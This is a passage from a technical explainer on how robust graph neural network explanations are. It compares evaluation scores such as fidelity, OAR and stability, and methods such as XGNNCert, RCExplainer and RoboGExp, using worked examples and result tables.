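RoHeX is also too new to have had much outside scrutiny. The organisers of the conference that accepted it moved the event from April 2026 to the end of June, according to IR Anthology's *Huaming Wu*, a publication list for one of RoHeX's designers. No other group seems to have published a test of RoHeX under random noise or under an attack on its explanations. The attack on V-InFoR came two years after V-InFoR, and its results were much less favourable than those of the designers' own experiments.

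## Do the usual scores measure robustness?

Most of the evidence for V-InFoR relies on $F_{NS}$, a score that depends only on how an explanation relates to the prediction on the corrupted graph, not on whether it matches the explanation from before the corruption. The score can therefore fall even if the explainer made no mistake, or rise even if the explainer did nothing better. Scores that do compare the two explanations have other weaknesses, and researchers disagree about whether an explanation should stay the same when the graph is corrupted.

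### Two reasons in one graph

In the averaging example, a node with neighbours 3, 0 and 0 gains a neighbour with value 5 and keeps its positive label, because the mean stays above 0.5. In the original graph, the edge to 3 is sufficient and necessary for the positive label. In the corrupted graph, the edge to 3 and the edge to 5 are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. An explainer that returns the original edge to 3 therefore gets the same $P_S$ and $P_N$ as one that returns the added edge to 5.

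Necessity has fallen because the graph now contains two edges that are each enough to produce the label. No single edge is necessary any more, so an explainer limited to one edge can't score higher on necessity. An explainer allowed two edges could return both, which together would be sufficient and necessary.

This effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose an explainer has a $P_S$ of 0.85 and a $P_N$ of 0.40 on clean graphs, which gives an $F_{NS}$ of 0.54. If noise adds a second reason to 40% of the graphs whose explanation was necessary, and the explainer still returns the original reason every time, $P_N$ falls to 0.24 and $F_{NS}$ to 0.37. That drop of 0.17 is about the average on BA-3Motifs at 20% noise. Noise also damages the motifs themselves, so redundancy is unlikely to be the whole cause, but $F_{NS}$ can't separate the two. Scoring the ground-truth motif on both the clean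 and the noisy graphs would help separate them, because the explainer can't cause a drop in the motif's own necessity.

Comparisons between explainers on the same corrupted graphs are more reliable, since the redundancy is the same for all of them. V-InFoR's higher necessity is evidence that the edges it selects matter more to the model's prediction than the baselines' edges do, but not that it recovers the reason for the prediction before the corruption.

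### Necessity near the decision boundary

The opposite effect might explain why V-InFoR's $F_{NS}$ on Mutag rose slightly after the GRABNEL attack. If GRABNEL stops at the first edit that changes the prediction, the attacked graph lies just past the decision boundary, and removing almost any supporting edge may change the prediction back.

Suppose an attacker adds three neighbours with value 0 to the original 3, 0 and 0. The mean falls to 0.5, so the label becomes negative. Each of the five edges to a 0 is now sufficient for the negative label, and also necessary, because removing it raises the mean to 0.6. An explainer that picks one edge at random would see its average $F_{NS}$ rise from 0.33 to 0.83, because five of the six edges are now both sufficient and necessary, compared with one of three before the attack. If the attacker had added ten zeros instead of three, the mean would be 0.23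 and no single edge would be necessary.

The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. PGExplainer's score on Mutag also rose slightly at two of the attack budgets, which fits the hypothesis. But on BA-3Motifs, a larger budget lowered the necessity of all six standard explainers. V-InFoR's rise of about 0.01 could also be due to chance. A direct test would be to record the gap between the two highest class scores for each attacked graph and check whether necessity is greater where the gap is small.

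### Fragments unlike the training data

$P_S$ and $P_N$ have a second problem, even without corruption. Computing them requires running the model on the explanation subgraph alone or on the graph with that subgraph removed, and the training data probably contained neither kind of input. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a nitro group in Mutag, an explanation with two edges. The model was trained to be accurate on whole molecules, so its output on this fragment may mean very little.

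A model might, for instance, label every small fragment "non-mutagenic". Every explanation of a non-mutagenic molecule would then count as sufficient and every explanation of a mutagenic one as insufficient, whichever edges the explainer chose. The model can also err in the other direction. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a molecule that is mutagenic because of an NH₂ group. Given only a harmless carbon–chlorine bond from that molecule, the model still predicts "mutagenic", so the bond looks like a good explanation.

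*GInX-Eval* (2023) tested for this problem on Mutag by deleting uninformative edges and measuring the model's accuracy. Accuracy should have stayed constant, because the informative edges remained, but it fell. It fell less when the model was trained further on graphs with edges removed, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs caused part of the drop.

A good score can also come from a model that has learned little. *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise* (2023) studied GNNExplainer and PGExplainer after random changes to the graphs' labels. Explanation quality fell substantially, yet one current metric reached its best values when the labels were ambiguous. Sufficiency can behave this way because, if a model gives every graph the same output, any subgraph reproduces the prediction perfectly.

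### Removing a few edges at a time

Zheng and colleagues study two scores that resemble $P_N$ and $P_S$ but use probabilities instead of labels. $Fid_+$ is the average drop in the label's probability after removing the explanatory subgraph, and should be high. $Fid_-$ is the average drop after removing everything else, and should be low. Their remedy is to remove only a random part each time:

$$Fid_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G - E_{\alpha_1}(G_S))\right]$$

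$$Fid_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G_S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - G_S))\right]$$

Here $E_\alpha$ selects each edge with probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and averaged over 50 samples. Each test then removes about a tenth of the explanation or about a tenth of the rest, so the model receives graphs close to the original.

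To test the scores, they damaged ground-truth explanations by removing up to 90% of the correct edges and adding up to 90% of the other edges. They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the total number of edges removed or added. The ideal correlation for $Fid_+$ is −1, since worse explanations should score lower.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary $Fid_+$ | Robust $Fid_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
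| Graph convolutional network | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 |
| | BA-2motif | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| | Mutag | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | BA-2motif | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| | Mutag | −1.000 | −1.000 |

On Mutag, the ordinary score was nearly useless for one model and perfect for the other, so how serious the problem is depends on the model. The robust score was close to ideal in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, both scores ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because the graph isomorphism network generalises poorly on that task.

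The perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each one compares average scores at only six levels of damage. The averages are in the right order, but the score for a single explanation could still be unreliable. The robust score also ignores the size of the explanation, so an explainer that returns the whole graph gets the best possible score.

Removing only a few edges at a time creates a new problem, because it can give redundant evidence too low a score. Suppose an explanation contains both of a molecule's nitro groups. Either group is enough for the prediction, and a group stops working if it loses a nitrogen–oxygen bond. Removing the whole explanation changes the prediction. But if each bond has a 10% chance of being removed, both groups lose a bond in only 3.6% of samples, so the robust $Fid_+$ is close to zero.

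### Changing everything except the explanation

Fang and colleagues' score, OAR (OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness), is based on the idea that if an explanation contains most of the relevant evidence, it should be hard to change the prediction by editing the rest of the graph. The ideal score would be the smallest number of such edits that changes the prediction. However, that number is hard to find, and if the explanation is very good, there may be no edits that change the prediction.

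OAR therefore keeps the explanatory subgraph fixed, randomly changes the rest of the graph and measures how much the average probability of the predicted label shifts. A smaller shift means a better explanation. To give unrealistic graphs less weight in the average, OAR trains a variational graph autoencoder on the dataset and weights each altered graph by how well the autoencoder reconstructs it. A simpler version, SimOAR, has no autoencoder and changes only a small share of the edges.

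Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by each score and compared these rankings with a ranking by recall against the ground truth. They included an older, generation-based score, which uses a generative model to fill in the rest of the graph around the explanatory subgraph before running the GNN.

| Dataset | Removal | Generation | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-3Motifs | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
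| TR3 (synthetic) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-sp (digits) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutag | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Six explainers make 15 pairs, and these values match the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Fang and colleagues call them Kendall correlations, but those usually run from −1 to 1. Here chance would give 0.5, so the removal and generation scores did worse than chance on MNIST-sp. OAR did much better than both on every dataset. Bias in the generative model's training data probably distorts the generation score. If molecules with chlorine usually also contain NH₂, the model adds NH₂ to a fragment with chlorine, and the GNN then predicts "mutagenic" because of the NH₂.

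OAR is slower than removal, taking 1.78 milliseconds per Mutag graph compared with 0.13, and training its autoencoder can take far longer than the scoring. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR for most purposes, and acknowledge that agreement with recall is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

Despite its name, OAR measures how robust the prediction is when the explanation stays fixed, not whether the explanation survives an attack. In the averaging example, fixing the edge to 3 and deleting the edge to 5 lowers the output from 2 to 1, while fixing the edge to 5 and deleting the edge to 3 lowers it only to 1.67. For deletions like these, OAR would give the added edge, the one to 5, the better score. This correctly describes the model on the corrupted graph but would mislead someone trying to recover the original reason for the prediction.

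### Mixed graphs, retrained models and noisy messages

Another way to avoid unfamiliar fragments is to put the explanation inside a realistic graph. *MixupExplainer* (2023) joins the explanatory subgraph to the supposedly label-irrelevant part of another, randomly chosen graph. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) questions the claim that the mixture matches the original distribution. The borrowed part can also spoil the test if it contains evidence for a label. For example, if it includes a nitro group, the model will predict "mutagenic" however poor the explanation is.

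Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Soft Masks*, argue that fractional edge masks make such leaks unavoidable, because an edge with a small weight still carries some information. Their explainer, HPME, uses graph pooling, which groups nodes together, to select whole subgraphs, and it replaces entire structures when mixing graphs. It also uses a generalised graph information bottleneck to compress the irrelevant part. HPME's AUC against the ground truth was 0.971 on BA-2motif and 0.861 on Benzene. The word "robust" in the paper's full title refers mainly to the unfamiliar inputs that explainers create, which is a different problem from false edges in the user's graph.

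Some researchers instead change the model used to score the explanation. *GInX-Eval* fine-tunes the GNN each time it removes more edges. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predicted links in knowledge graphs, uses a separate evaluator trained on graphs with missing edges. It doesn't drop edges uniformly, as is usual, because the explanation of a predicted link usually lies close to the entities involved. Retraining makes the outputs on fragments more meaningful, but they then come from a different model than the one being explained, as with GSAT's fine-tuning.

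The most recent of these remedies concerns masking. Multiplying the message along an edge by a mask value $\rho$ also shrinks the message. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the resulting loss of scale "Scale Drift". They found that a graph's vectors moved away from their original values even when the mask came from the ground-truth explanation. A correct explanation can therefore look insufficient because the total signal is weaker.

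In one layer with unchanged inputs, a mask value of 0.5 on every edge halves each message's length and quarters its squared length. In deeper layers, masking can occasionally make a message larger. If a node adds up 3 and −2, masking the −2 completely raises the total from 1 to 3. But in Luo, Yin and colleagues' measurements, messages shrank across datasets and models, and the gap between masked and unmasked messages widened from layer to layer.

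NICE replaces the lost part of each message $m$ with noise:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, \epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has the same length as $m$ and a random direction. Its dot product with $m$ averages to zero, so the expected squared length is $\rho\|m\|^2 + (1-\rho)\|m\|^2 = \|m\|^2$. For example, multiplying the message (3, 4) by a mask of 0.25 shrinks it to (0.75, 1), reducing its length from 5 to 1.25. Under noise corruption, half of the original message remains, and the noise restores the average squared length to 25.

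NICE then learns which messages it must restore to recover the prediction, with a penalty for restoring many and for results that vary with the noise. It scores each edge by adding up that edge's contribution along the path from full corruption to this partial restoration. Across eight benchmarks, NICE improved average recall by 8.67% and AUC by 7.57% over the best baseline, but these scores measure agreement with the ground truth, not stability. Noise corruption only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because a message with a normal length and a random direction may still be unlike anything in the training data.

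None of these remedies has become standard. In 2026, *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* still described the shift between training graphs and explanatory subgraphs as largely overlooked. For corrupted graphs, even a perfect remedy would only make faithfulness measurements more accurate. It would not measure stability, which requires comparing at least two explanations.

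### When similar explanations differ in accuracy

Li, Geisler and colleagues compared explanations before and after GXAttack using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of edge scores have the same proportions. On Syn2, the attack reduced accuracy against the ground truth by 0.267, but the similarity was still 0.975. Random flips barely affected accuracy but gave a lower similarity of 0.945. In six of the seven datasets, cosine similarity made the harmless random flips look more damaging than the attack.

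The similarity may have depended mainly on how many edges the attacker changed. Li, Geisler and colleagues set the top quarter of edges to 1 and the rest to 0 before comparing explanations. If they compared edges across the whole Syn2 graph, each explanation contained about 242 of the 970 listed edges. A similarity of 0.975 would then mean that about six of those 242 edges differed, and 0.945 that about 13 did. These counts are close to the numbers of edges that the attack and the random baseline flipped. Most of the compared edges would have been far from the node whose label was being explained, so the similarity would have stayed high even if the edges that mattered changed.

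Cosine similarity can also mislead when the edge scores are fractions. If two edges score 0.51 and 0.49 before corruption and 0.49 and 0.51 after it, the similarity is 0.999, but an explainer that keeps one edge returns a different one. If the scores change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.8, the similarity is only 0.82, but the top edge is the same. A robustness test for explanations made of the top $k$ edges should therefore compare those edges before and after corruption, near the prediction being explained.

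Li, Geisler and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity and loss of accuracy aren't necessarily related. This is one reason they left out real datasets, where they would have had to rely on measures like cosine similarity because there is no ground truth.

### What "stability" means in 2026

Two recent papers define stability in ways that give very different results. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated about two million explanations with eight explainers on ten tasks. Their stability score compares repeated runs on the same unchanged graph. For two sets of edge scores, each rescaled to length 1, it is

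$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2\|_2$$

averaged over many pairs of runs. A gradient method performs the same calculation each time, so its two sets of scores are identical apart from rounding, and its stability is 1.00 or very close to it. That value would be the same if one false edge could overturn the whole explanation. Nerini and colleagues are explicit that the score doesn't measure robustness to changes in the input. They use it to identify explainers that users have to run several times, which is also the check that GNNExplainer's results under attack needed.

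The scale of this stability score also needs care. Two explanations that share no edges and have no negative scores are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so their stability is 0.29 rather than 0. Two explanations with a cosine similarity of 0.975 have a stability of 0.89.

Nerini and colleagues found that several widely used explainers had high stability but very poor "pertinence", their measure of faithfulness. To compute pertinence, they remove edges in the explainer's order of importance and count how often the model's output falls faster than it does with a random order. An explainer can therefore be stable and still rank edges little better than chance. Comparing against random removals is fairer than comparing against the full graph alone, because random removals also produce unfamiliar graphs.

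Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, measure something closer to robustness. They explain several altered copies of a graph and compare those explanations with the one for the original:

$$\text{stab}(G_S) = \sum_{i} R_i \cdot \text{sim}(G_S, G_S^{(i)})$$

Here $G_S^{(i)}$ is the explanation of copy $i$, and $R_i$ combines the explanation's fidelity with its interpretability, which depends on how well it matches familiar motifs. The method generates copies by random walks over the original graph and keeps those most similar to the original. Since a random walk follows existing edges, the copies probably contain few or no false edges.

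The weight $R_i$ makes the result hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.8 with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the total, as does a similarity of 0.4 with a weight of 1. An explainer could therefore raise its "stability" by becoming more faithful, even if its explanations became no more alike. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their score combines the other two measures rather than capturing an independent property.

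They also use two similarity functions, one from a variational graph autoencoder and one from a graph neural tangent kernel, which compares graphs as an infinitely wide GNN would. They warn against comparing values across the two. The kernel's values are unscaled and have no upper limit, so a larger number may reflect only a different unit.

The similarity function also determines what counts as a change. If an explainer switches from one nitro group to another in the same molecule, the two explanations share no edges, so they are scored as completely different by an edge-based measure. A measure that compares the subgraphs' shape and atom types could score them as nearly identical. A chemist who wants to know what kind of group caused the prediction may prefer the measure based on shape and atom types, but one who plans to modify a particular part of the molecule needs the edge-based measure.

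### Should an explanation stay fixed?

These definitions reflect a disagreement about what an explanation is for. Li, Geisler and colleagues want explanations to withstand small graph edits that preserve the prediction, as do Wang, Yin and colleagues. This makes sense for users, because someone who gets the same prediction but very different explanations for two nearly identical graphs has little reason to trust either explanation. An attacker may also be able to choose which explanation that person sees.

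Nerini and colleagues argue, by contrast, that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour, even where that behaviour differs from what people consider the right answer. On this view, the explanation should change if the corruption changed the evidence the model relies on, as GXAttack's effect on the predicted probabilities suggests it did.

Requiring the probability to stay the same as well would reduce the disagreement but not end it. Suppose the corruption adds one neighbour with value 5 and four with value 0 to the original 3, 0 and 0. The mean is still $8/8 = 1$, so the output is identical. But by occlusion, the edge to 5 now scores 0.57 and the edge to 3 only 0.29, so the most important edge has changed.

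When judging explainers of a given model, there is a stronger case for letting explanations change with the model's evidence. An explainer that fails to show such a change gives false reassurance, especially if the new evidence is an attacker's edge. But this justifies instability only when the new explanation fits the model better. One can test this by scoring both explanations on the corrupted graph, provided the old edges are still there. If the old explanation scores as well or better, as it should in the example of the malicious user, the change was unjustified.

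This comparison can't use $P_S$ and $P_N$ alone, because they give both edges in the averaging example the same result. It needs a score that responds to probabilities, preferably one that keeps the test graphs realistic. The best choice of score depends on the aim:

| Aim | Suitable score | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether repeated runs agree | Similarity between runs on the same graph | False edges |
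| Measure how easily an attacker can change the explanation | Share of top-$k$ edges replaced, compared with random edits and repeated runs | Whether the model's evidence also changed |
| Check whether the explanation fits the model on the graph it received | Robust fidelity or SimOAR, with explanations of equal size | Whether the evidence was there before the corruption |
| Find the structure that determines the true label | Recall or AUC against the ground truth | Whether the model uses that structure |
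| Check whether a subgraph alone preserves the label, or its removal changes it | $P_S$ and $P_N$, listed separately | Redundant evidence and unfamiliar fragments |

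## What other ways are there to make explanations robust?

Unlike V-InFoR, XGNNCert has a proven limit on how much a few false edges can change its explanations. Changing up to a certain number of edges can't alter the prediction or replace more than a certain part of the explanation. RCExplainer and RoboGExp look for subgraphs that remain good explanations when the graph changes, and VIB-GSL repairs the graph before the model uses it. But XGNNCert and VIB-GSL replace the model already in use, RoboGExp has to solve a problem that is intractable in general, and RCExplainer, like V-InFoR, has no guarantee.

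### How XGNNCert divides a graph

Li, Pang and colleagues built XGNNCert on the idea of having many voters each classify a different part of a graph. If each edge can affect only one voter, an attacker who changes three edges can change at most three votes.

XGNNCert first assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups. It pads the two node numbers with zeros and joins them, so the pair 12 and 21 becomes "00120021". A hash function turns this text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, and the remainder after dividing that number by $T$ determines the group. The group depends only on the node numbers, so an attacker can't move an edge to another group by changing the rest of the graph.

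The simplest design would give each voter the edges of one group, but the resulting graphs are nearly empty. Explanation accuracy with this design was between 0.04 and 0.10. XGNNCert therefore adds extra edges to make hybrid subgraphs:

$$\mathcal{E}_H^i = \mathcal{E}^i \cup \bigcup_{j \in S_i} \mathcal{E}_C^j$$

Here $\mathcal{E}^i$ contains the graph's real edges in group $i$, and $\mathcal{E}_C^j$ contains every possible node pair in group $j$, connected or not. $S_i$ is a random selection of the other groups, usually 30% of them. The extra pairs are the same for all graphs on these nodes, so a changed edge still affects only the hybrid subgraph of its own group. Changing $M$ edges therefore alters at most $M$ of the $T$ hybrid subgraphs.

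### Two votes and a theorem

The GNN classifies each hybrid subgraph, and the most common label wins. An ordinary explainer such as PGExplainer then scores the edges in every hybrid subgraph given that label. An edge gets a vote each time its score is in the top 30% or so. The explanation consists of the $k$ real edges with the most votes.

Suppose a molecule's 45 hybrid subgraphs give 35 votes for "mutagenic" and 10 for "non-mutagenic". Each changed edge can flip at most one vote. After any 12 changes, "mutagenic" still wins by at least 23 to 22, so the prediction stays the same.

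Let the explanation have three edges, A, B and C, with these votes:

| Pair of nodes | Status | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the explanation | 12 |
| B | In the explanation | 9 |
| C | In the explanation | 6 |
| D | Other real edge | 4 |
| E | Other real edge | 2 |
| X | Not in the graph | 5 |
| Z | Not in the graph | 3 |
| All others | Not in the graph | 1 or fewer |

In the worst case, each change takes one vote from each of A, B and C and gives one to every other pair. After two changes, B has 7 votes, X has 7 and D has 6. Only X can replace an original edge, so at least two of the original edges survive. After three changes, B has 6 votes, X has 8 and D has 7, so X and D can both enter and perhaps only A survives. XGNNCert would therefore certify that two edges survive any two changes. By the same reasoning, at least one edge survives any four changes, but a single change could replace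 C.

Apart from terms for breaking ties, the theorem requires $M$ to satisfy two conditions:

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_b - 1}{2} \right\rfloor, \qquad n_l - n_h > 2M$$

The first protects the label, where $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the winning label and the runner-up. The second ensures that at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ explanatory edges survive. Here $n_l$ is the number of votes for the $\lambda$-th strongest edge in the explanation, and $n_h$ is the number for the $(k-\lambda+1)$-th strongest competitor. The competitors are the other real edges and the $M$ strongest missing pairs, since an attacker can add at most $M$ edges. For two surviving edges in the example, $9 - 4 = 5$, which is more than 4 but not more than 6, so $M$ is 2.

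The result holds for every attack within the limit, including future ones. It may understate how robust the explanations are, because one change is unlikely to lower the votes of all the explanatory edges at once. Li, Pang and colleagues leave open whether a larger bound is possible.

### What the certificate covers

On the synthetic house graphs, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two explanatory edges would survive an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes. That is many changes for graphs that average 15.6 edges, but the guarantee covers only two of the explanation's five or six edges (the paper gives both sizes), so most of the explanation could still change.

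The surviving edges may not be correct either. Li, Pang and colleagues describe them as ground-truth edges, but the theorem compares the new explanation with XGNNCert's own earlier one, so if the earlier explanation included wrong edges, the certificate covers those too.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't delete any edge in the explanation, on the grounds that a user would notice, but accidental noise can delete those edges. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to node features either, because every hybrid subgraph contains all the nodes and a single altered feature could affect every vote.

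The voting reduces accuracy, especially on the two molecular datasets, Benzene and FC. The table compares XGNNCert, at its default of 70 groups, with PGExplainer and a graph convolutional network used in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Explanation accuracy, ordinary | With XGNNCert | Prediction accuracy, ordinary | With XGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| Diamond | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.965 | 0.935 |
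| Wheel | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.900 |
| Benzene | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.758 | 0.723 |
| FC | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.692 |

On FC, XGNNCert lost 30% of PGExplainer's accuracy. Using fewer groups would have reduced this loss (the FC score was 0.452 with 50 groups), but it also generally lowers the certified number of changes.

A more basic problem is that most of the votes hardly depend on the graph's edges. A house graph has about 16 edges, so at most 16 of the 70 hybrid subgraphs can contain a real edge from their own group. The other 54 or more would be identical for any graph with the same nodes. This makes the votes hard to attack, but they also can't reflect much of what the edges contribute to the label. The voting classifier still labelled 93.5% of the diamond graphs correctly, so the node features probably reveal much of the label in that dataset. If a label depended on the edges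 alone, most of the votes would be uninformative.

The votes for individual edges have the same weakness. With 70 groups, a typical pair of nodes appears in about 21 hybrid subgraphs even if the graph has no edge between them, and in one more if it does. The explanation can therefore be very stable but insensitive to the evidence in this particular graph. Li, Pang and colleagues measured agreement with the ground truth, which doesn't show how faithful the explanations are to the voting classifier.

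### Retraining, node order and cost

XGNNCert works with any GNN and any explainer that scores edges, but it isn't purely post-hoc. A GNN trained only on ordinary graphs often mislabels hybrid subgraphs (35% to 65% of them in one test with 30 groups), so Li, Pang and colleagues trained the GNN on hybrid subgraphs as well. The explanation then describes the retrained model's vote, and an organisation that wants the guarantee has to use that vote for its predictions too.

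The explainer has to return the same scores every time, which excludes GNNExplainer. In tests, two GNNExplainer runs on the same graph differed in an average of 37% to 77% of the explanatory edges, depending on the dataset.

XGNNCert's results also depend on how the nodes are numbered, since the hash uses those numbers. Atom numbering is arbitrary, so two files describing the same molecule could produce different explanations. Across five random numberings, average explanation accuracy varied little on Benzene (a standard deviation of 0.007) and more on FC (0.037), but these averages don't show whether each molecule's explanation stayed the same.

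Explaining a graph takes $T$ runs of the ordinary explainer, though they can run in parallel. The extra node pairs are a bigger obstacle for large graphs. An Ogbg-ppa graph has about 243 nodes, which form 29,403 pairs. With the default settings, each of the 70 hybrid subgraphs would contain about 8,800 of these pairs, almost four times the number of real edges in the graph.

The certificate applies only to whole-graph classification. To certify the explanation of one node's label, every voter would need to see that node and enough of its surroundings, and each changed edge would still have to affect only a few voters. Li, Pang and colleagues leave this to future work.

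### RCExplainer

The certificate limits how many edges an attacker can replace. RCExplainer, introduced in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, instead tries to base explanations on patterns in the model that many graphs share. It aims to find a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, and to keep that set the same under random noise.

RCExplainer works on the vector that the GNN computes for the whole graph after its last convolution. If the later layers use only ReLU or other piecewise-linear functions, flat boundaries divide the space of these vectors into regions, and the model predicts a single class within each region. RCExplainer looks for regions that contain many training graphs. The number of boundaries can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so it samples some of them and selects a useful subset step by step.

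Suppose a model gives two classes the scores $2x_1$ and $x_2 + 1$, where $(x_1, x_2)$ is the graph's vector. The boundary between them is where $B(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ equals zero. For a single boundary, RCExplainer's loss has these two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{same} = \text{sigmoid}\big(-B(G)\,B(G_S)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{opp} = \text{sigmoid}\big(B(G)\,B(G \setminus G_S)\big)$$

The first loss is small if the explanatory subgraph is on the same side of the boundary as the full graph, and the second is small if the rest of the graph is on the other side. With the full graph at (2, 1), $B$ is 2. An explanatory subgraph at (1.5, 0.5) has a $B$ of 1.5 and a loss of 0.05. If the rest of the graph is at (0.5, 1), its $B$ is −1 and its loss is 0.12. At (1.5, 1), it would still be on the full graph's side, and its loss would be 0.88. When a region has several boundaries, the rest of the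 graph has to cross only one of them.

These losses train a small network that scores edges from the GNN's node vectors, as in PGExplainer. The trained network no longer needs the boundaries, so explaining a new molecule takes about 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for GNNExplainer.

The robustness test took the top eight edges of the original explanation and measured how well the scores after noise still ranked those edges above the others. RCExplainer had the best results, although PGExplainer was about as good on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules that share many structures such as carbon rings. On the other two datasets, a version of RCExplainer trained on the model's class probabilities instead of its decision boundaries was clearly less stable, so training on many graphs doesn't explain the whole improvement.

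Like V-InFoR, RCExplainer leaves the model unchanged and offers no guarantee. It applies only to piecewise-linear networks, as Li, Geisler and colleagues also point out. These tests covered only minor corruption, since the noise was random and preserved the prediction. When RCExplainer is used, false edges can still shift the node vectors it scores, as they can with PGExplainer.

### Explanations that survive any *k* changes

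Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, turned robustness into part of the definition of an explanation. Their method, RoboGExp, explains the labels of nodes. Let $f(v, G)$ be the label that the model gives node $v$ in graph $G$. A subgraph $G_w$ is a $k$-robust counterfactual witness for the label $l$ if

$$f(v, G_w) = l \quad \text{and} \quad f(v, \tilde{G} \setminus G_w) \neq l$$

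for the original graph and for every graph $\tilde{G}$ that differs from it by at most $k$ flips outside $G_w$, with $f(v, \tilde{G}) = l$ throughout. In other words, the explanation has to be sufficient and necessary, and to remain so whichever $k$ pairs of nodes someone connects or disconnects.

A robust witness remains valid when the graph changes, although an explainer run on the changed graph could return another valid witness with different edges. XGNNCert instead guarantees that an explanation keeps some of its edges, but those edges may no longer be sufficient or necessary for the prediction.

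The definition is strict. In the averaging example, where a node has neighbours with values 3, 0 and 0, the edge to 3 is sufficient and necessary for the positive label, and remains so if either of the other edges is removed. But if the graph also contains an unconnected node with value 5, one flip can make it a neighbour, and the label then stays positive without the edge to 3. That edge therefore isn't a robust witness even for $k = 1$, and neither is any other proper part of the original neighbourhood. If RoboGExp finds no witness, it returns the whole graph, which satisfies the definition by convention but doesn't explain the label.

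Checking sufficiency and necessity on one graph takes two runs of the model, but checking robustness means accounting for every combination of flips. A molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms, so there are about 94,000 ways to flip two pairs and 127 billion ways to flip five. Qiu and colleagues prove that checking whether a subgraph is a robust witness is NP-hard and that finding one is co-NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does either quickly in every case.

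They identify an easier case, a type of GNN called APPNP. It computes class scores for each node from that node's features, then averages the scores using PageRank weights, which depend on how easily a random walk from the target reaches each node. If there is also a limit on the flips at each node, an algorithm can find the most damaging set of flips in polynomial time. It minimises the margin

$$m_{l,c}(v) = \min_{E_k}\; \pi_{E_k}(v)^\top (Z_l - Z_c)$$

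where $E_k$ is a set of flips, $\pi_{E_k}(v)$ holds the PageRank weights after those flips, and $Z_l$ and $Z_c$ hold the nodes' scores for the label $l$ and a rival label $c$. If the margin stays positive for every rival, no permitted set of flips changes the label.

However, this test seems incomplete because it searches for flips that weaken the label, so it misses those that make an explanation unnecessary by strengthening the label. Connecting the neighbour with value 5 passes the margin test because the label stays positive, but it makes the edge to 3 unnecessary. This contradicts the assumption in the proof sketch that an explanation that is necessary on the original graph stays necessary after any flips.

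Qiu and colleagues' main experiment used a three-layer graph convolutional network, for which the fast exact method isn't available. They explained the labels of 20 papers in the Citeseer citation network and allowed 20 flips. The two baselines also look for edges whose removal changes the label, but neither is designed for robustness. One of them, CF², requires the edges to be sufficient as well.

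| Explainer | Change in the explanation | Label changes without the explanation | Label changes on the explanation alone | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGExp | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 66 |
| CF² | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 132 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 78 |

The first column is the number of edits needed to turn the old explanation into the new one, divided by the size of the larger of the two. RoboGExp's explanations changed less than half as much as the others and were smaller. RoboGExp took 59% as long as CF-GNNExplainer and 12% as long as CF².

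True witnesses would score 1 and 0 in the two middle columns. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to nodes that have no useful witness. The results are also weak evidence about false edges, because the flips mainly deleted edges. Twenty flips are only about 0.2% of Citeseer's 9,104 edges.

RoboGExp and V-InFoR are both post-hoc methods, but RoboGExp can't explain severe corruption. A subgraph fails RoboGExp's definition if a few edge flips outside it change the label. V-InFoR is instead designed to include the edges responsible for the new label.

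### Repairing the graph first

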